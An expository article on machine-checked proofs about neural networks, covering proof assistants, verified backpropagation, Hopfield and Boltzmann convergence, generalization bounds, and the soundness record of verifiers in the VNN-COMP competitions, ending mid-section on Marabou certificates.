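# Machine-checked proofs about neural networks: what they establish, and why verified parts do not make a verified system

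## What it means for a computer to check a proof about a neural network

A machine-checked proof about a neural network is a proof of a theorem about the network, written in a formal language and checked step by step by a computer program. Engineers mostly judge neural networks by running them on examples and counting their mistakes. A proof can cover every input of a stated kind, including inputs nobody thought to test, and a reader who distrusts the proof's author, now often an AI, can run the check again. But the theorem is about a mathematical object, and somebody still has to connect that object to the software that runs in a car or a data centre.

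### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a function: a list of numbers goes in and a list of numbers comes out. It consists of layers, which are simpler functions, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The commonest kind, the linear layer, computes its i-th output as

b_i + Σ_j W_ij · x_j

which means that it multiplies each input x_j by a number W_ij, called a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b_i, called a bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does well on example data. Afterwards they are ordinary fixed numbers.

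Stacking linear layers gains nothing by itself, because a linear function of a linear function is linear. So designers put a nonlinear function between them, very often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(t) = max(t, 0).

Here is a complete network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one output, y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
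y = h1 − h2

The network's weights are all 1 or −1, and its biases are all 0. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, the sum is 1.5 and the difference is 0.5. Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither, and y = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If x2 were larger than x1, the difference would be negative and h2 would be 0.

One might want to know how this network behaves near that input. A reasonable property to ask for is that the output is above 0.5 whenever x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. In symbols:

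∀ x1, x2 ∈ ℝ: (0.9 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.1 and 0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6) ⇒ y(x1, x2) > 0.5

Many of the properties that people try to prove about trained networks have a form that Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write as ∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)). Here f is the network, P is a condition on the input (the precondition) and Q is a condition on the output (the postcondition). The field's oldest benchmark, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has properties of this kind. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

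### Testing, verifying and proving

A program could test the claim by running the little network on a grid of a thousand values of x1 and a thousand values of x2. It would find y above 0.5 at all million points, but it would not check the points in between. A network this small could be tested on every input, since computers store fractions with limited precision. In the usual 32-bit format the region contains about 13 trillion pairs of inputs, and a machine doing a billion evaluations a second would test them all in under four hours. But a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and even if each pixel could only be black or white there would be 2^784 images, so testing can only cover a sample. Collecting more data does not solve this, because, as Cordeiro and colleagues observe of robustness (the property that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output),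 the claim also covers inputs that are not in the data set.

A neural network verifier, or verifier for short, is a program that takes one trained network and one property and tries to prove or refute the property automatically. The leading verifiers compute ranges that each layer's outputs cannot leave (bound propagation). When those ranges are too loose, they split the problem into cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest round of an annual competition between verifiers. Each problem consisted of a network, a precondition and postcondition, and a time limit. A verifier could answer that the property holds, answer that it fails and supply a counterexample, or give no answer. It earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

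The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Verifiers gave no comparable evidence when they answered that a property holds, so a wrong answer of this kind can go unnoticed if no rival verifier finds a counterexample. The competition still caught many errors. In its main track, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result, a count that also includes violations claimed without a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems and had one incorrect result. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 incorrect results, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955. Ladner and colleagues name requiring verifiers to supply a proof when they answer that a property holds as a longer-term goal.

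The errors can be confined to unusual cases. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes one in an earlier program by Leino and colleagues. The program adds an extra output to a classifier, which should exceed all the others whenever the prediction is not robust. When two of the ordinary outputs were exactly equal, the program computed the extra output wrongly, so its certificates of robustness could be false.

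A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, that mechanically checks definitions, theorems and proofs written in it by people or AI systems. A theorem in a proof assistant consists of a formal statement, which is the exact claim together with all the definitions it uses, and a separate proof that establishes it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates the difference with an incorrect version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean should never accept a proof of it.

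Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), gives a small example of proof checking in *Lean*. It defines a number n as odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, a user can supply k = 1, and Lean confirms that 2 · 1 + 1 = 3, regardless of how the user found that value. If the user supplies k = 2 instead, Lean rejects the proof because 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

Real proofs are longer, but the division of work is the same. The proof kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, checks each finished proof against the rules of the logic and accepts or rejects it. Everything else, including the person, the AI, and the search programs that Lean users call tactics, only produces candidate proofs. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean users rely on, explains that nobody has to trust tactics, however complicated they are, because their output must be a proof in the kernel's own language. *A Trustworthy Proof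 Checker* applied the same idea in the early 2000s to programs that strangers send along with a proof that they are safe to execute. A bug in the recipient's checker is then a security hole, so the checker has to be small, simple and readable. The programs that search for proofs are "often large and ugly", which is acceptable because the checker examines their output.

People now rely on this arrangement for proofs too long for anyone to read through. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to over 13 million lines. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in November 2026, mathematicians rushed to check it with con-leche, as its creator Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. Con-leche is a Lean proof checker with its own machine-checked proof that it does its job.

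Neural network verifiers can also serve as the untrusted searcher. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that a mature verifier is so complex that proving the whole program correct would be close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output evidence that a much simpler program checks. In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) used this principle to build a framework for writing, running and verifying networks in Lean. "The verifier is not the claim," they write; the claim is a statement about the function that the network computes.

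In one example, a single-layer classifier of handwritten digits labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 of the 360, a checker written in Lean also confirmed, using bounds supplied by another program, that the classification stays the same under every change of at most 0.02 to each input value. The check covers a whole region around each of those 318 images, whereas the test covered only the image itself.

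### From the theorem to a safe system

Suppose someone has proved the property of the little network in Lean, and the network is part of a machine that brakes when y is above 0.5. Several steps separate the theorem from a machine that brakes when it should, and each can fail in a different way.

1. The intended property can be the wrong one to want, for instance if the machine also has to brake for sensor readings outside the region.
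2. The formal statement can differ from the intended property: swap the two ends of an interval, and the theorem covers only values of x1 that are at least 1.1 and at most 0.9, of which there are none, so it is true of every network and useless.
3. The axioms, which are statements the proof assistant accepts without proof, can include a false one, and from a false axiom a proof can reach a false conclusion.
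4. The proof kernel can have a bug that lets an invalid proof through.
5. The arithmetic can differ, because the theorem is about exact real numbers and the machine rounds, which matters whenever y comes close to 0.5.
6. The code that runs can compute another function than the one in the theorem, say because an export tool stored the weights in a different order.
7. The surrounding system can undo a perfectly good guarantee by feeding the network readings from a miscalibrated sensor, or by failing to act on y.

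Lean deals with very little of this list. On the second link, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". If the proof kernel works, its acceptance of a proof means that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use. Everything beyond that must be either proved separately or taken on trust.

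The trusted base is everything that must be right, without proof, for a guarantee to hold. One of the best accounts of a trusted base comes from outside machine learning. seL4 is a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof about its C code and, for some processors, about the compiled program too. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) and some 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. Devices that can write to memory directly must be absent or well behaved. The logic must be consistent, and the proof assistant must have checked this particular proof correctly. The seL4 developers warn that the assumptions about hardware and code "are much more likely to cause problems" than these last two.

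The same idea gives theorems about neural networks a recognisable form. LeanDojo's *Why Verification Matters*, part of the documentation for George and colleagues' framework, describes this form as a checked artifact plus named boundary assumptions implying a claim about the model. For example, if a graphics processor does the arithmetic, one of the named assumptions should be that its results agree with the formal definition of each operation.

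Even with so many conditions, a proof establishes more than testing can. After a million successful tests, the little network could still fail on any input that nobody tried, and the test results don't show which. After a proof, if the machine's output ever falls to 0.5 or below for an input inside the region, then something in the trusted base is false. The seL4 developers point out that a complete list of assumptions reduces what people have to trust from many thousands of lines of code to a few small, specific pieces, which they can then inspect, test or prove. The list does not grow with the number of inputs the theorem covers.

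Tests keep one advantage over proofs. They run the actual system, with its rounding, compiler and hardware, so they can expose a false assumption on which the proof rests. This happened with lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean with a machine-checked theorem that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gigabyte returns the original. *log who watches the watchers* reports that its author had an AI agent attack the library over a weekend with tools that search for crashes. More than 105 million runs found no memory faults in the verified code. The agent did find two bugs, one in a part of the library that had no specification and the other in the runtime that every compiled Lean program depends on.

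## Theorems about layers, gradients and learning that hold for any weights

The small network's property depended on its weights. If the weight of x2 in h1 were −1 instead of 1, h1 and h2 would be equal and the output would always be 0. Other theorems hold for any weights because they are about a kind of layer, a training method or a whole family of networks. Once proved, such a theorem applies to every network of the right shape, at any point in its training, but it has the drawback of applying equally to good and useless networks.

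### The backward pass

To train a network, a program computes a loss L, a single number that is large when the network's outputs are wrong. It then computes the derivative of L with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which L would change if that weight changed slightly. The list of these derivatives is the gradient. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats the process with new examples.

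Because the network is a chain of layers, the program can compute the gradient from the last layer backwards, which is why the method has the name backpropagation. Suppose a layer turns inputs x into outputs y, and the program already has the derivative of L with respect to each output y_i. Call it v_i. The derivative with respect to an input x_j is then

∂L/∂x_j = Σ_i v_i · ∂y_i/∂x_j

The numbers ∂y_i/∂x_j form a table called the layer's Jacobian, and the formula multiplies the vector v by this table. The result is a vector-Jacobian product (VJP), and the routine that computes it is the layer's backward function. The backward function never has to multiply two Jacobians. Koonce (2026), in *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, a book with accompanying Lean code, points out that each such multiplication would take about 130 million operations for layers with 512 inputs and outputs. Multiplying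 a vector by one Jacobian takes about 500 times fewer operations.

In Koonce's code, a layer comes with a record that has two fields: the backward function and a proof that its result equals the sum above for every x, v and j. Lean does not accept the record without the proof. The sum uses the definition of the derivative in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, so the theorem is about the ordinary derivative of calculus.

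The linear layer, which Koonce calls a dense layer, is the easiest case. Each ∂y_i/∂x_j is just the weight W_ij, and the three derivatives that training needs are

∂L/∂x_j = Σ_i v_i · W_ij
∂L/∂W_ij = v_i · x_j
∂L/∂b_i = v_i

ReLU is harder. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the backward function should pass v_i on unchanged if x_i > 0 and replace it with 0 if x_i < 0. At exactly zero ReLU has no derivative. Training software has to return something there, and the standard libraries PyTorch and JAX return 0. Koonce's theorem about this rule therefore has a hypothesis:

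if x_k ≠ 0 for all k, then backward(x, v)_i = v_i when x_i > 0, and 0 otherwise

The code also contains a ReLU theorem without the hypothesis, but it is true by definition, because Koonce defines the backward function as the sum Σ_i v_i · ∂y_i/∂x_j itself. Mathlib sets a function's derivative to zero wherever the function is not differentiable, so if a single input to the layer is zero, this backward function returns zero for all of the layer's inputs. In actual software, a zero input blocks only its own gradient. Only the theorem with the hypothesis connects the usual rule to a real derivative.

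The little network shows both situations. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, take L to be the output y = h1 − h2. The derivatives with respect to h1 and h2 are 1 and −1. Both ReLU inputs are positive, so the ReLUs leave these derivatives unchanged, and the linear layer's formula gives 1 · 1 + (−1) · 1 = 0 for x1 and 1 · 1 + (−1) · (−1) = 2 for x2. These values are correct because y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 · x2 near that point. At x1 = x2 = 1, the second ReLU's input is exactly zero, and the usual rule gives a derivative of 1 with respect to x1. But y falls with slope 1 as x1 decreases and stays at 2 as x1 increases, so it has no derivative with respect to x1 at that point.

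Such points have measure zero, so an input drawn from a smooth distribution would almost never hit one. Real data are less smooth and can hit one. For example, a unit with a bias of 0 whose inputs are all black pixels, stored as 0, gets exactly zero.

### From layers to whole architectures

The chain rule joins the layer theorems together. Suppose one layer computes y from x and the next computes z from y, and v now holds the derivatives of L with respect to z. Then

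Σ_k v_k · ∂z_k/∂x_j = Σ_i (Σ_k v_k · ∂z_k/∂y_i) · ∂y_i/∂x_j

The second layer's backward function computes the bracket, and the first layer's backward function uses the result to compute the outer sum. So running the two backward functions in reverse order gives the exact VJP of the pair, provided that each layer is differentiable at the point where the network uses it. This theorem has the same form as the one for a single layer, so Koonce can attach a third layer in the same way. Two more rules cover networks that branch. The branches' gradients add if the network adds their results, and if it multiplies them, each branch's gradient includes the other branch's output as a factor.

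The longest chain in the book ends at the Vision Transformer, an image classifier. It cuts a picture into patches and repeatedly replaces the numbers describing each patch with weighted averages over all the patches. The averaging weights come from softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers p_i that sum to 1. Its backward function is p_i · (v_i − Σ_k p_k · v_k). Koonce proves the theorem for one block of the transformer and extends it by induction to a stack of any depth. The network trained in the book has 12 blocks and 5.5 million weights, but the proof does not depend on either number.

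Koonce's appendix on verification counts 48 theorems of this kind, covering layers, operators and whole architectures, and reports an audit of 421 theorems in all. None of them relies on an axiom added by the author, although earlier drafts took even the chain rule as one. According to *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* (2026), the page for the book's software, the whole-network theorems cover the image classifiers ResNet-34, MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-Tiny. For networks with ReLU or with max pooling, which picks the largest of several numbers, the theorems hold only where no ReLU input is zero and max pooling has no ties. The ConvNeXt theorem needs no such condition, because every function in that network is smooth as long as a small constant in its normalisation layers is positive. TorchLean, the framework by George and colleagues, also has proofs about backpropagation, and its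 *Autograd Proof Coverage* likewise lists ReLU separately from the smooth functions.

### Certigrad

In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) built a training system called Certigrad in an early version of Lean. They wanted proofs because gradient bugs are hard to notice. When a network learns badly, people tend to blame noisy data or a poor design. Selsam and colleagues cite a model in Theano, then a popular library, whose loss kept diverging midway through training. The developers agreed only after various experiments that the library was probably at fault, and they had still not found the cause.

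A small example in the same work shows how a proof attempt exposes such a bug. The function softplus is log(1 + eˣ), and a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). After applying the rules of calculus, Lean is left with the goal

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

which is false except at x = 0. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have used.

Certigrad handles networks with random steps inside them, so the loss is an average over the random choices, and each run of backpropagation gives only a random sample of the gradient. The main theorem is that these samples are unbiased:

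E[backprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇_θ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the network, θ its parameters and X the values the random steps produce. So, on average, backpropagation gives the true gradient of the average loss. The theorem does not limit how far the gradient from a single sample can be from that average.

Selsam and colleagues assumed the real numbers and integration, with their usual properties, and the derivative rules for basic functions such as exp and log. The matrix arithmetic ran in Eigen, an ordinary C++ library, so the theorem applies to the running program only if Eigen's operations match the formal ones. Their system trained a model of handwritten digits about as well as TensorFlow did. Mathlib has since made the calculus assumptions unnecessary, and Koonce proves the corresponding rules from Mathlib's definition of the derivative.

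### Training can still go wrong

A correct gradient gives the right direction for one small step, but doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. In one of Koonce's own training runs, a Vision Transformer was learning to sort photographs into 1,000 classes while the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, rose towards 0.0005. Once the rate passed about 0.00016, the network fell back to guessing. Its loss stuck near 6.9, which is ln 1000, the loss of a network that gives every class the same probability. Shortening the gradient whenever it got too long fixed the problem, so the successful run sometimes used something other than the exact gradient. The run is an imperfect example because it used JAX and low-precision arithmetic, and Koonce thinks noise from the low-precision arithmetic made the instability worse.

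A second comparison uses Imagenette, which has 9,469 training photographs in ten classes. Over five runs each, Koonce reports a median accuracy of 89.78% for ResNet-34 and 68.61% for ViT-Tiny. Both architectures have a machine-checked backward pass. The book's explanation is that convolutional networks like ResNet have built-in assumptions that are useful for images, such as that nearby pixels belong together, while a transformer like ViT has to learn them from data.

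Koonce also proves that a sufficiently accurate gradient step lowers the loss under a smoothness condition, and that a one-layer classifier meets this condition. But many steps that each lower the loss on the current examples can still produce a poor network.

### Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines

For some older kinds of network, people have proved where repeated updates lead. A Hopfield network has n neurons, each with the value 1 or −1, and every pair of neurons u and v shares a weight w_uv. The network updates one neuron at a time. Neuron u becomes 1 if Σ_v w_uv · s_v ≥ θ_u, and −1 otherwise. Here the sum runs over the other neurons, s_v is the current value of neuron v, and θ_u is a fixed threshold. A state is stable if no update changes it. The network serves as a memory when the patterns to remember are stable states, because updates may then restore a damaged pattern.

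Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025), in *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, proved in Lean that for all such weights and thresholds the network reaches a stable state after finitely many updates, provided that every neuron keeps getting its turn. If the neurons take turns in a fixed cycle, at most n · 2ⁿ updates are necessary. The proof uses a quantity called the energy:

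E = −½ Σ_{u≠v} w_uv · s_u · s_v + Σ_u θ_u · s_u

Whenever an update changes a neuron, either E falls, or E stays the same and a −1 turns into a 1. The network therefore never returns to a state it has left, and it has only 2ⁿ states.

The condition about turns came out of the formalization. Cipollina and colleagues say that textbooks often omit it, but the theorem is false without it, because a schedule could update one neuron forever and never update another that should change.

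The bound on the number of updates is 10,240 for ten neurons and more than 10³² for a hundred, so it is of little practical use for larger networks. The theorem also does not guarantee that the network recalls the right memory. For example, under the usual storage rule with all thresholds at zero, the exact negative of a stable pattern is also stable, barring ties. Cipollina and colleagues analyse when stored patterns are stable. The calculation is simple if the patterns are orthogonal, meaning that any two agree in exactly half their positions. Otherwise, an extra term can make them unstable, and real patterns are rarely orthogonal.

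A Boltzmann machine uses the same energy, but its neurons have the values 0 and 1 and it updates them at random. Neuron u becomes 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(ΔE/T)), where ΔE is the energy with the neuron at 1 minus the energy with it at 0, and T > 0 is a temperature. The machine never comes to rest, but Cipollina and colleagues prove that, from any starting state, the probability of finding it in a state s approaches a value proportional to e^(−E(s)/T). They also prove that no other distribution stays unchanged under the updates.

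The result does not cover how long this takes, which can be a very long time for large networks. The accompanying theorem about learning covers the gradient for a single training pattern in a machine without hidden neurons, but Boltzmann machines normally learn from many patterns and often have hidden neurons. The attention step in current transformer models matches the update rule of a continuous kind of Hopfield network, but the convergence theorem is about the discrete kind and does not carry over.

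### The Isabelle formalization

In *Formalizing Neural Networks*, Brucker and Stell (2026) prove in Isabelle that different formal definitions of a feed-forward network, in which information flows from input to output without loops, agree. One definition is a graph of neurons joined by weighted arrows, as textbooks draw it. Another is a sequence of layers, as in TensorFlow, which they build both from lists, which are better for computing, and from matrices, which are better for general proofs. All these definitions give the same outputs for networks that both the graph and layer kinds can express, so a user can prove something about the matrix version and calculate with the lists.

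The development also includes a tool that converts trained networks exported from TensorFlow.js, including the binary weights file, into Isabelle definitions. If an imported network misclassifies an image, all the definitions give the same wrong answer. Brucker and Stell have to prove a separate theorem about each network to learn anything about its behaviour, which they do for small examples.

### Generalization bounds

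A generalization bound limits how far a trained network's error rate on new examples can be from its known error rate on the training examples. If a network is fixed in advance, its average error on many examples drawn independently from one distribution is probably close to its expected error. But training chooses the network using the examples, so it may choose one that happens to do well on just those. The bound therefore has to hold for every network that training could have chosen, which again means for any weights.

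Bagnall and Stewart proved a bound of this type in Rocq in 2019. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, note that it allows only a finite set of possible parameters. The textbook argument for finite sets adds up the chances that each network's training error is misleading. If there are N possible networks, then with probability at least 1 − δ none of them has a true error rate that exceeds its training error rate by more than

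√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Weights stored in a computer have finitely many possible values, so N is finite, but it can be very large. The one-layer digit classifier in Koonce's book has 7,850 parameters of 32 bits each, so N = 2^251,200. With 60,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With only 2 bits per parameter, it would give 0.30.

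Sonoda and colleagues formalized a bound that measures how flexible the family of networks is instead of counting its members. Give each example in the sample a random sign, +1 or −1, and look for the network whose losses line up best with the signs. The average strength of this match, over all signs and samples, is the family's Rademacher complexity R_n. A family that can match random signs well can also fit accidents of the training data. The theorem is

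P(largest gap ≥ 2R_n + ε) ≤ exp(−ε²n / 2b²)

where the gap is the difference between average loss on the sample and expected loss, the largest gap is over the whole family, and every loss lies between −b and b. For b = 1, n = 60,000 and ε = 0.01 the right-hand side is about 0.05. The formal version also has technical conditions that textbook arguments often leave implicit. They allow real-valued weights if, among other things, the loss depends continuously on them.

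Applying this to a trained network still requires a bound on R_n for the network's family. Sonoda and colleagues prove one for linear predictors whose weights are limited in size, where R_n shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If a family is flexible enough to match every pattern of signs, R_n equals b and the theorem's bound on the gap is 2b, the largest gap possible.

The bound also holds only for new data from the same distribution as the training data, and Lean cannot check where photographs come from. Koonce's software includes a demonstration classifier of plant leaves that scores 99.57% on laboratory photographs and 17.80% on photographs taken in fields. A valid bound for the laboratory photographs would not apply to the field photographs.

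Independence can also fail, and less visibly. Koonce reports 98.62% accuracy on a sign-language dataset when the images are split at random into training and test sets, but 77.94% when all the images of each hand are kept in the same set.

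## Theorems about the behaviour of one trained network

Unlike a theorem that holds for any weights, a theorem about one trained network can distinguish a good network from a useless one, because its proof uses the actual weights. But it covers no other network, so anyone who retrains the network needs a new proof.

### What people try to prove

The most studied claim is robustness. A classifier f gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose x0 is an image, c is its correct class and ε is a small positive number. The form that Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, use is equivalent to

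∀x: ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ f_c(x) > f_i(x) for every other class i

Here ‖x − x0‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the formula allows all the pixels to change at once, each by at most ε. Other definitions use Euclidean distance, and some require only that the prediction stays the same, whether or not it was right.

Engineers also want other guarantees, and the networks in the 2026 verification competition give examples. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that predict where a record sits in a database, for which the claim is an output bound: the prediction must not be off by more than a given amount. Networks that estimate how many records a query will match should be monotonic, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Monotonicity compares two inputs to one network. Equivalence compares two networks f and g on the same input:

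∀x: P(x) ⇒ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ

For example, the network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) is equivalent to 2 · x2, with δ = 0, wherever x1 ≥ |x2|.

This year's version of the competition's file format is the first that can express claims about several networks, or about several runs of one network. One of the first benchmarks to use it was about monotonicity in the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. All 50 of its claims were false, and four tools found a valid counterexample to every one.

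### Bound propagation

The little network is small enough to show how a verifier works. The claim was that y > 0.5 whenever x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The simplest method carries a range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time:

x1 + x2 is in [1.3, 1.7]
x1 − x2 is in [0.3, 0.7]

Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes neither. The smallest possible h1 minus the largest possible h2 is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the largest h1 minus the smallest h2 is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. So y is in [0.6, 1.4], which proves that y > 0.5.

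These interval bounds do not prove that y > 0.7, although it is true. They allow y = 0.6, which would require x1 to be 0.9 in h1 and 1.1 in h2 at the same time. A better method tracks how each number depends on the inputs. It represents h1 as x1 + x2 and h2 as x1 − x2, so x1 cancels and y = 2 · x2. The range is then [0.8, 1.2], which proves both claims.

This worked exactly because neither ReLU's input could change sign. Suppose x1 may lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Then t = x1 − x2 runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and no single linear formula gives h2 = ReLU(t) over that range. A verifier can still put a straight line above it, through the two end points of the graph:

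h2 ≤ 1.1 · (t + 0.1) / 1.2

Substituting this into y = x1 + x2 − h2 gives roughly y ≥ 0.083 · x1 + 1.917 · x2 − 0.092. The right-hand side is at least 0.716 in this wider region, which proves y > 0.7. Plain intervals would have given a lower bound of −0.2.

When a calculation requires a line below ReLU instead, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. The best slope depends on the property being proved. α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds, much as training adjusts weights. It runs on a graphics processor and handles all the neurons in a layer together.

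### Exact search and its cost

In the wider region y never actually falls below 0.8, so the claim y > 0.75 is true, but the bound of 0.716 does not prove it. The verifier can then split the problem according to the sign of t:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and y = 2 · x2 ≥ 0.8.
- If x1 ≤ x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2 ≥ 0.9.

One of the two must hold, so y ≥ 0.8 throughout. Splitting always works in principle, because once the verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is linear and linear programming can settle the question exactly. But n ReLUs can give 2ⁿ cases, and the aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs each, so they can give up to 2^300, or about 10^90, cases. Verifiers therefore compute bounds after every split and split further only where the bounds are still too loose.

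There is probably no way to avoid a long search in the worst case, because verification includes the problem of satisfying a logical formula. Take a formula made of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and represent false by 0 and true by 1. A network can compute

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

for this clause. The result is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Inputs between 0 and 1 would be meaningless, so the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Its output is the sum of all these terms. That output is 0 for some input exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula. To prove that the output is always positive is therefore to prove that the formula has no solution.

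Deciding whether such formulas can be satisfied is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Because of this translation, finding a counterexample to a network property is at least as hard. It is also no harder, because once the sign of every ReLU's input is given, linear programming can quickly find a counterexample with those signs or rule one out. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete too, and Sälzer and Lange proved in 2021 that this holds even for very simple networks.

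Actual networks are often much easier to verify than the worst case. The first attempts at the aircraft problems took from seconds to days each, and some did not finish. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The table shows how the winner did on this and some other benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
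| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13 thousand | 186 | 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| ResNets for 100 classes of image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Small vision transformers | 68 to 76 thousand | 200 | 123 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to prove. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change, while the ResNet and transformer sets exclude problems that a basic method could already prove. The transformers are also tiny, with two or three layers.

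The regions can also be very small. In a benchmark for indoor robots, each problem is to determine whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves by a distance on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner settled 99 of the 100 problems.

Training can make networks easier to verify, but it lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small colour photographs into ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust on 66.0% when each colour value could change by 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts reached the 1,000-second time limit.

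### What "verified" means when a verifier reports it

The competition can expose a false "verified" only if somebody else has a valid counterexample. The tool SobolBox shows how weak this test is. It runs a network on many well-spread inputs, searches from the most extreme results for more extreme ones, and reports that a property holds if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Yet the 2026 competition credited SobolBox with 204 of them in the main track, and it had only two incorrect results of any kind. A year earlier it had 55 incorrect results, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Its correct answers earned the same points as answers backed by a valid proof.

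Wrong claims of verification are harder to detect on the vision transformer benchmark, because its proposers removed most problems for which an attack found a counterexample. In 2023 a verifier called Marabou reported that it had verified every problem in the benchmark. Nobody had a counterexample, but the answers later turned out to be unsound because of an issue with an external solver. In 2026 a different tool, ACT, reported all 200 problems as verified and got full points, while the competition's winner verified 123. The results are compatible with ACT having either a much better method for these networks or a bug. ACT did give ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

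Zhou and colleagues found a way to test verifiers without waiting for a rival to find a counterexample. They trained small networks to misclassify a point chosen in advance and to resist attack everywhere else nearby. Because these aims conflict, they trained each network to prefer the wrong class at the chosen point by only a slight margin, and used attacks from the previous 300 rounds of training as well as the current one. They then attacked each finished network with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and kept only the planted counterexamples that the attacks missed. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks.

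Any verifier that reports one of these 206 problems as verified is wrong. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both did so for networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it. On one such network, with nine planted counterexamples, both tools reported all nine problems as verified when they split on ReLUs. Both tools computed their bounds with the same library, which was written for windows that move by exactly their own width. In these networks the window moved by a different distance, and the library gave wrong bounds without a warning. Because the tools shared this bug, their agreement was no evidence that either was right. The library's developers have since fixed it.

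The 2023 version of Marabou gave false "verified" answers on 19 of 20 planted problems in vision transformers and on all ten in another network. Its developers suspected the connection to the external solver, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false "verified" answers in the test, though neither supported the transformers. For plain fully connected networks and most of the convolutional ones, none of the tools gave false "verified" answers.

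In 2026 the competition included a new set of such problems and 100 networks built from logical formulas whose answers the organisers knew. These two benchmarks made up less than 5% of the main track but accounted for the only incorrect result from α,β-CROWN, the only one from CORA and all 14 from a simple baseline tool. Agate's very high count of incorrect results came partly from a last-minute bug that spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out.

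Vibecheck finished a close second overall and was one of the five tools without an incorrect result. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Its record is good evidence that it usually works, but the pooling code also had a good record until somebody tried an unusual window and found an error.

### Certificates from Marabou

One remedy is to make the verifier produce evidence when it outputs that a property holds. Marabou can do this using the Farkas lemma, a result about linear equations and inequalities.

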